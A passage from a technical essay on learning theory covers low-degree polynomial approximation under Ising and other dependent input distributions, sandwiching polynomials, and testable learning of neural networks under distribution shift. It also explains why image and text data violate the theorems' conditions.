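Let $Tf$ be the average of $f$ over the noise. If noise rarely changes the output of $f$, then $Tf$ is close to $f$, with a mean squared error of at most four times the noise sensitivity $\mathrm{NS}_\delta$. The decay result shows that $Tf$ has little high-degree content, since its part orthogonal to all polynomials of degree below $r$ has mean square at most $(1-\delta)^{cr}$. Combining the two errors, some polynomial $p$ of degree below $r$ satisfies

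$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[(f-p)^2] \;\le\; 8\,\mathrm{NS}_\delta + 2(1-\delta)^{cr}.$$

The noise sensitivity here is under $\mu$, but most known bounds are for uniform bits. Chandrasekaran and colleagues bound the noise sensitivity under an Ising model by that under uniform bits at a higher noise rate. They add Gaussian noise to a linear function of the string $x$, with the noise chosen so that the bits of $x$ are independent given the noisy result. This makes the Ising model a mixture of product distributions. The noisy result also contains no more information about $x$ than revealing each bit with some fixed probability below 1. They then use the identity of Blais, O'Donnell and Wimmer to go from product distributions to uniform bits.

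For AC0, this route would give a degree that grows too quickly as the error shrinks, so the paper instead uses the sum $\sum_S \rho^{|S|} \hat f(S)^2$ with $\rho$ slightly above 1. This sum gives extra weight to high degrees and no longer describes any noise, but Tal's theorem implies that it stays below 3 for a suitable $\rho$. The resulting degree has the same form as Tal's, $(\log M)^{d-1}\log(1/\varepsilon)$, with a constant that depends on $d$ and the interactions.

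The table gives the exponent $k$ in the learning time $n^k$. It omits constants and, except in the first row, factors logarithmic in $1/\varepsilon$. $C$ is a constant that depends on the model. The Ising columns apply when interactions are weak enough to meet each version's conditions.

| Functions | Uniform inputs | Ising, first version | Ising, rewritten version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-$d$ circuits of polynomial size | $(\log n)^{d-1}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $(\log n)^{Cd}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $(\log n)^{d-1}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
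| One halfspace | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ |
| AND of $m$ halfspaces | $\log(m+1)/\varepsilon^2$ | not covered | $\log(m+1)/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Any function of $m$ halfspaces | $m^2/\varepsilon^2$ | not covered | $m^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Monotone functions | $\sqrt n/\varepsilon$ | $(\log n)^{C}\sqrt n/\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt n/\varepsilon$ |

The paper also lists an exponent of $k/\varepsilon^2$ for signs of degree-$k$ polynomials, but this must be a slip for $k^2/\varepsilon^2$. When $k = \sqrt n$, the function in Gotsman and Linial's conjecture has total influence of about $0.68n$ under uniform bits, so a large share of its weight is at degrees of order $n = k^2$.

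The constants are again too large for practical use. For a grid where each input has four neighbours and $A_{ij} = 0.1$, so that an isolated pair would agree 55% of the time, a classical condition of Dobrushin's gives $\alpha \approx 0.6$ and hence $c \approx 0.087$. For one threshold neuron and a mean squared error of 0.1, the degree bound is then about 1.9 million, compared with 570 for uniform bits.

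### Strong dependence in large groups only

A distribution can be far from independent even if every small group of its bits is uniform. For example, if we draw uniformly from the strings in $\{-1,1\}^n$ whose bits have product $+1$, any $n-1$ of the bits are uniform and independent, but together they determine the last one.

*Sandwiching polynomials* handle such distributions. Suppose two polynomials of degree at most $k$ satisfy $p_{\text{low}}(x) \le f(x) \le p_{\text{up}}(x)$ on every string, and the gap $p_{\text{up}} - p_{\text{low}}$ averages at most $\varepsilon$ under uniform inputs. Let $\mu$ be any distribution in which every group of $k$ bits is uniform. A polynomial of degree $k$ has the same average under $\mu$ as under uniform inputs, because each of its terms involves at most $k$ bits. Therefore

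$$\mathbb{E}_\mu|p_{\text{up}} - f| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\mu[p_{\text{up}} - p_{\text{low}}] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{uniform}}[p_{\text{up}} - p_{\text{low}}] \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The sign of $p_{\text{up}}$ is also wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, because it is always right when $f = +1$, and a wrong sign when $f = -1$ means an error of at least 1.

For the AND of 20 bits, we can take $p_{\text{low}} = -1$ and let $p_{\text{up}}$ be the AND of the first seven bits. The gap is 2 when those seven bits are all true and 0 otherwise, so it averages $2/128$, or about 0.016, under uniform inputs.

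Mark Braverman proved in 2009 that every AC0 circuit has sandwiching polynomials whose degree is a power of the logarithm of its size and of $1/\varepsilon$, with an exponent that depends on the depth. Sandwiching is stronger than Fourier concentration, since a truncated Fourier expansion can lie above $f$ on some strings and below it on others. The condition that every $k$ input bits be jointly uniform allows very strong dependence among larger sets of bits, but real data seldom meet it even for $k = 2$, because neighbouring pixels are correlated. Often they fail it for $k = 1$, because a pixel in the corner of a digit image is almost always black.

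However, the first inequality in the chain holds for every distribution. Anyone who has the two polynomials can bound the error on new inputs by averaging the gap between the polynomials over those inputs, without knowing $f$ on any of them. In the web-form example above, where half the forms lack one field and 2.5% are blank, the first seven fields are all complete 80% of the time. The average gap is 1.6, so the bound gives no useful guarantee, and the user knows not to rely on $p_{\text{up}}$.

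### Testing new inputs before trusting a polynomial

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, develop such checks for neural networks with real-valued outputs. The learner receives labelled examples from a training distribution and unlabelled inputs from a new one, about which it assumes nothing. It either rejects or returns a function $h$. If it accepts, then with high probability

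$$L_{\text{new}}(h) \;\le\; \min_f L_{\text{train}}(f) + \min_f\,[L_{\text{train}}(f) + L_{\text{new}}(f)] + \varepsilon,$$

where $L$ is the root mean squared error and $f$ ranges over a class of networks. If the two input distributions are identical, the learner must accept with high probability. It may reject any other distribution, including one on which $h$ would have worked well.

The guarantee is simpler for a surrogate because the labels on both distributions are the outputs of one fixed network. If that network is in the class, both minimums are 0 and the error on the new inputs is at most $\varepsilon$.

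The test has to compare combinations of features, not just each feature separately. Suppose a network outputs $x_2$, the surrogate outputs $x_1$, and the two bits agree 90% of the time in training. Their mean squared difference is $4 \cdot 0.1 = 0.4$. If the bits become independent in the new data, the difference rises to 2, although each bit has the same mean and variance as before.

For inputs in a bounded region, the learner compares the mean square of every combination of a set of features on the two distributions, and rejects if any ratio is noticeably above 1. It finds the largest ratio by solving an eigenvalue problem. In the example with features $x_1$ and $x_2$, the largest ratio is 5, for $x_1 - x_2$. The features come from a *kernel*, a formula that gives inner products of polynomial terms without listing the terms, so the number of features depends on the number of sampled inputs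 rather than the number of monomials.

For unbounded inputs, the learner checks that the averages of low-degree monomials match those of the training distribution. This takes a lot of computation for images. Comparing two quadratic polynomials involves their squared difference, which has degree 4, and a 784-pixel image has more than 15 billion products of four different pixels.

Both versions need a polynomial that is close to the network at every point of a ball, not only on average. Such a polynomial exists because the weights and the slopes of the activation functions are bounded. The training distribution must also have light tails, and in the bounded case rare, very large values must not dominate any low-degree polynomial. The table gives running times for $n$ inputs, $k$ neurons in the first layer, $t$ layers of weights and outputs of size at most $M$.

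| Network | Training inputs in the unit ball | Training inputs with Gaussian-like tails |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, sigmoid | polynomial in $n$, $M$ and $1/\varepsilon$ | $n^{\mathrm{poly}(k\log(M/\varepsilon))}$ |
| One ReLU unit | $\mathrm{poly}(n,M)\cdot 2^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ | $n^{\mathrm{poly}(\log(M)/\varepsilon)}$ |
| $t$ layers, sigmoid | $\mathrm{poly}(n,M)\cdot 2^{O((\log 1/\varepsilon)^{t-1})}$ | $n^{\mathrm{poly}(k\log M\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{t-1})}$ |
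| $t$ layers, any activation with slope at most 1 | $\mathrm{poly}(n,M)\cdot 2^{\tilde O(k\sqrt k\, 2^{t-1}/\varepsilon)}$ | $n^{\mathrm{poly}(k\,2^{t-1}\log(M)/\varepsilon)}$ |

The result for one hidden layer of sigmoid units is efficient in theory, but it assumes that the inputs have Euclidean length at most 1 and that the weights are bounded by constants. A string of 784 bits has Euclidean length 28, and scaling it down to length 1 makes the first-layer weights 28 times larger. In the last row, the exponent is about 20,000 for a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, before constants and logarithmic factors.

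Someone who can run the network on the new inputs can compare its outputs with the surrogate's directly, and doesn't need a certificate. A certificate is useful when the network is unavailable or takes too much compute to run, or when the surrogate is meant to replace it.

### Where text and images break the conditions

The pinned Poincaré condition has a consequence that one can estimate from data. If we take $h$ to be a single input $x_i$, only one term on the right-hand side is nonzero, and the inequality becomes

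$$\alpha \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(x_i \mid \text{all other inputs})]}{\mathrm{Var}(x_i)}.$$

So $\alpha$ is at most the share of a pixel's variance that the other pixels leave unexplained. If the other pixels explain 95% of some pixel's variance, then $\alpha \le 0.05$. For a function of degree 784, the highest possible, the general theorem then guarantees only that erasing half the pixels reduces the remaining signal by about 1%. The version for at most four neighbours gives an even weaker guarantee, with $c$ around $10^{-50}$.

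Using one indicator bit for each word or brightness level makes $\alpha$ exactly 0, because the other bits in a group always determine the remaining one. A more compact code avoids this problem, but it doesn't make neighbouring pixels or words less predictable.

Images and text also have dependence that doesn't weaken with distance. A photograph taken at night is dark throughout, and a name from the first page of a story can reappear on the last. The subject of a document affects the probability of words throughout it. Strong spatial mixing rules out this kind of dependence, and even weak dependence of this kind can violate the Poincaré condition.

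Suppose a fair coin chooses the "topic" $s = \pm 1$ of a string of 785 bits, and each bit independently equals $s$ with probability 0.6. Any two bits have a correlation of only 0.04, but the majority of all the bits almost always equals $s$. A single bit can change the majority only when the other 784 are tied, which has a probability of about three in a billion. The majority has variance 1, so $\alpha$ is at most 0.0000025.

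Low-degree approximation of the majority still works well here. The linear polynomial $(x_1 + \dots + x_{785})/157$ has a mean squared error of about 0.03, compared with 0.36 for the best linear polynomial under uniform inputs. The majority is easier to approximate than under uniform inputs because the bits are usually far from a tie. The Poincaré condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for low-degree approximation.

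The theorems also require the function to be stable. They apply to AC0 circuits and to functions of a few halfspaces because those classes have low noise sensitivity under uniform inputs, but no such bound covers trained networks in general. One could measure a network's stability on real data by erasing parts of an input, filling them in with a generative model, and checking how often the output changes. The result would depend on how well the generative model matches the true conditional distribution. Even a very stable network might not have a low-degree approximation, because the proof that stability implies one relies on high-degree functions decaying under noise, which nobody has proved for natural images or text.

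The topic example suggests a way to extend the theory to data that form a few clusters with weak dependence inside each. Every cluster then has its own accurate low-degree polynomial, and a second low-degree polynomial could indicate whether an input belongs to that cluster. Multiplying the two polynomials for each cluster and summing the products would give a single polynomial for all the data. But the first polynomial may take very large values on the other clusters, so a proof would have to show that the second is small enough there to keep the product small.
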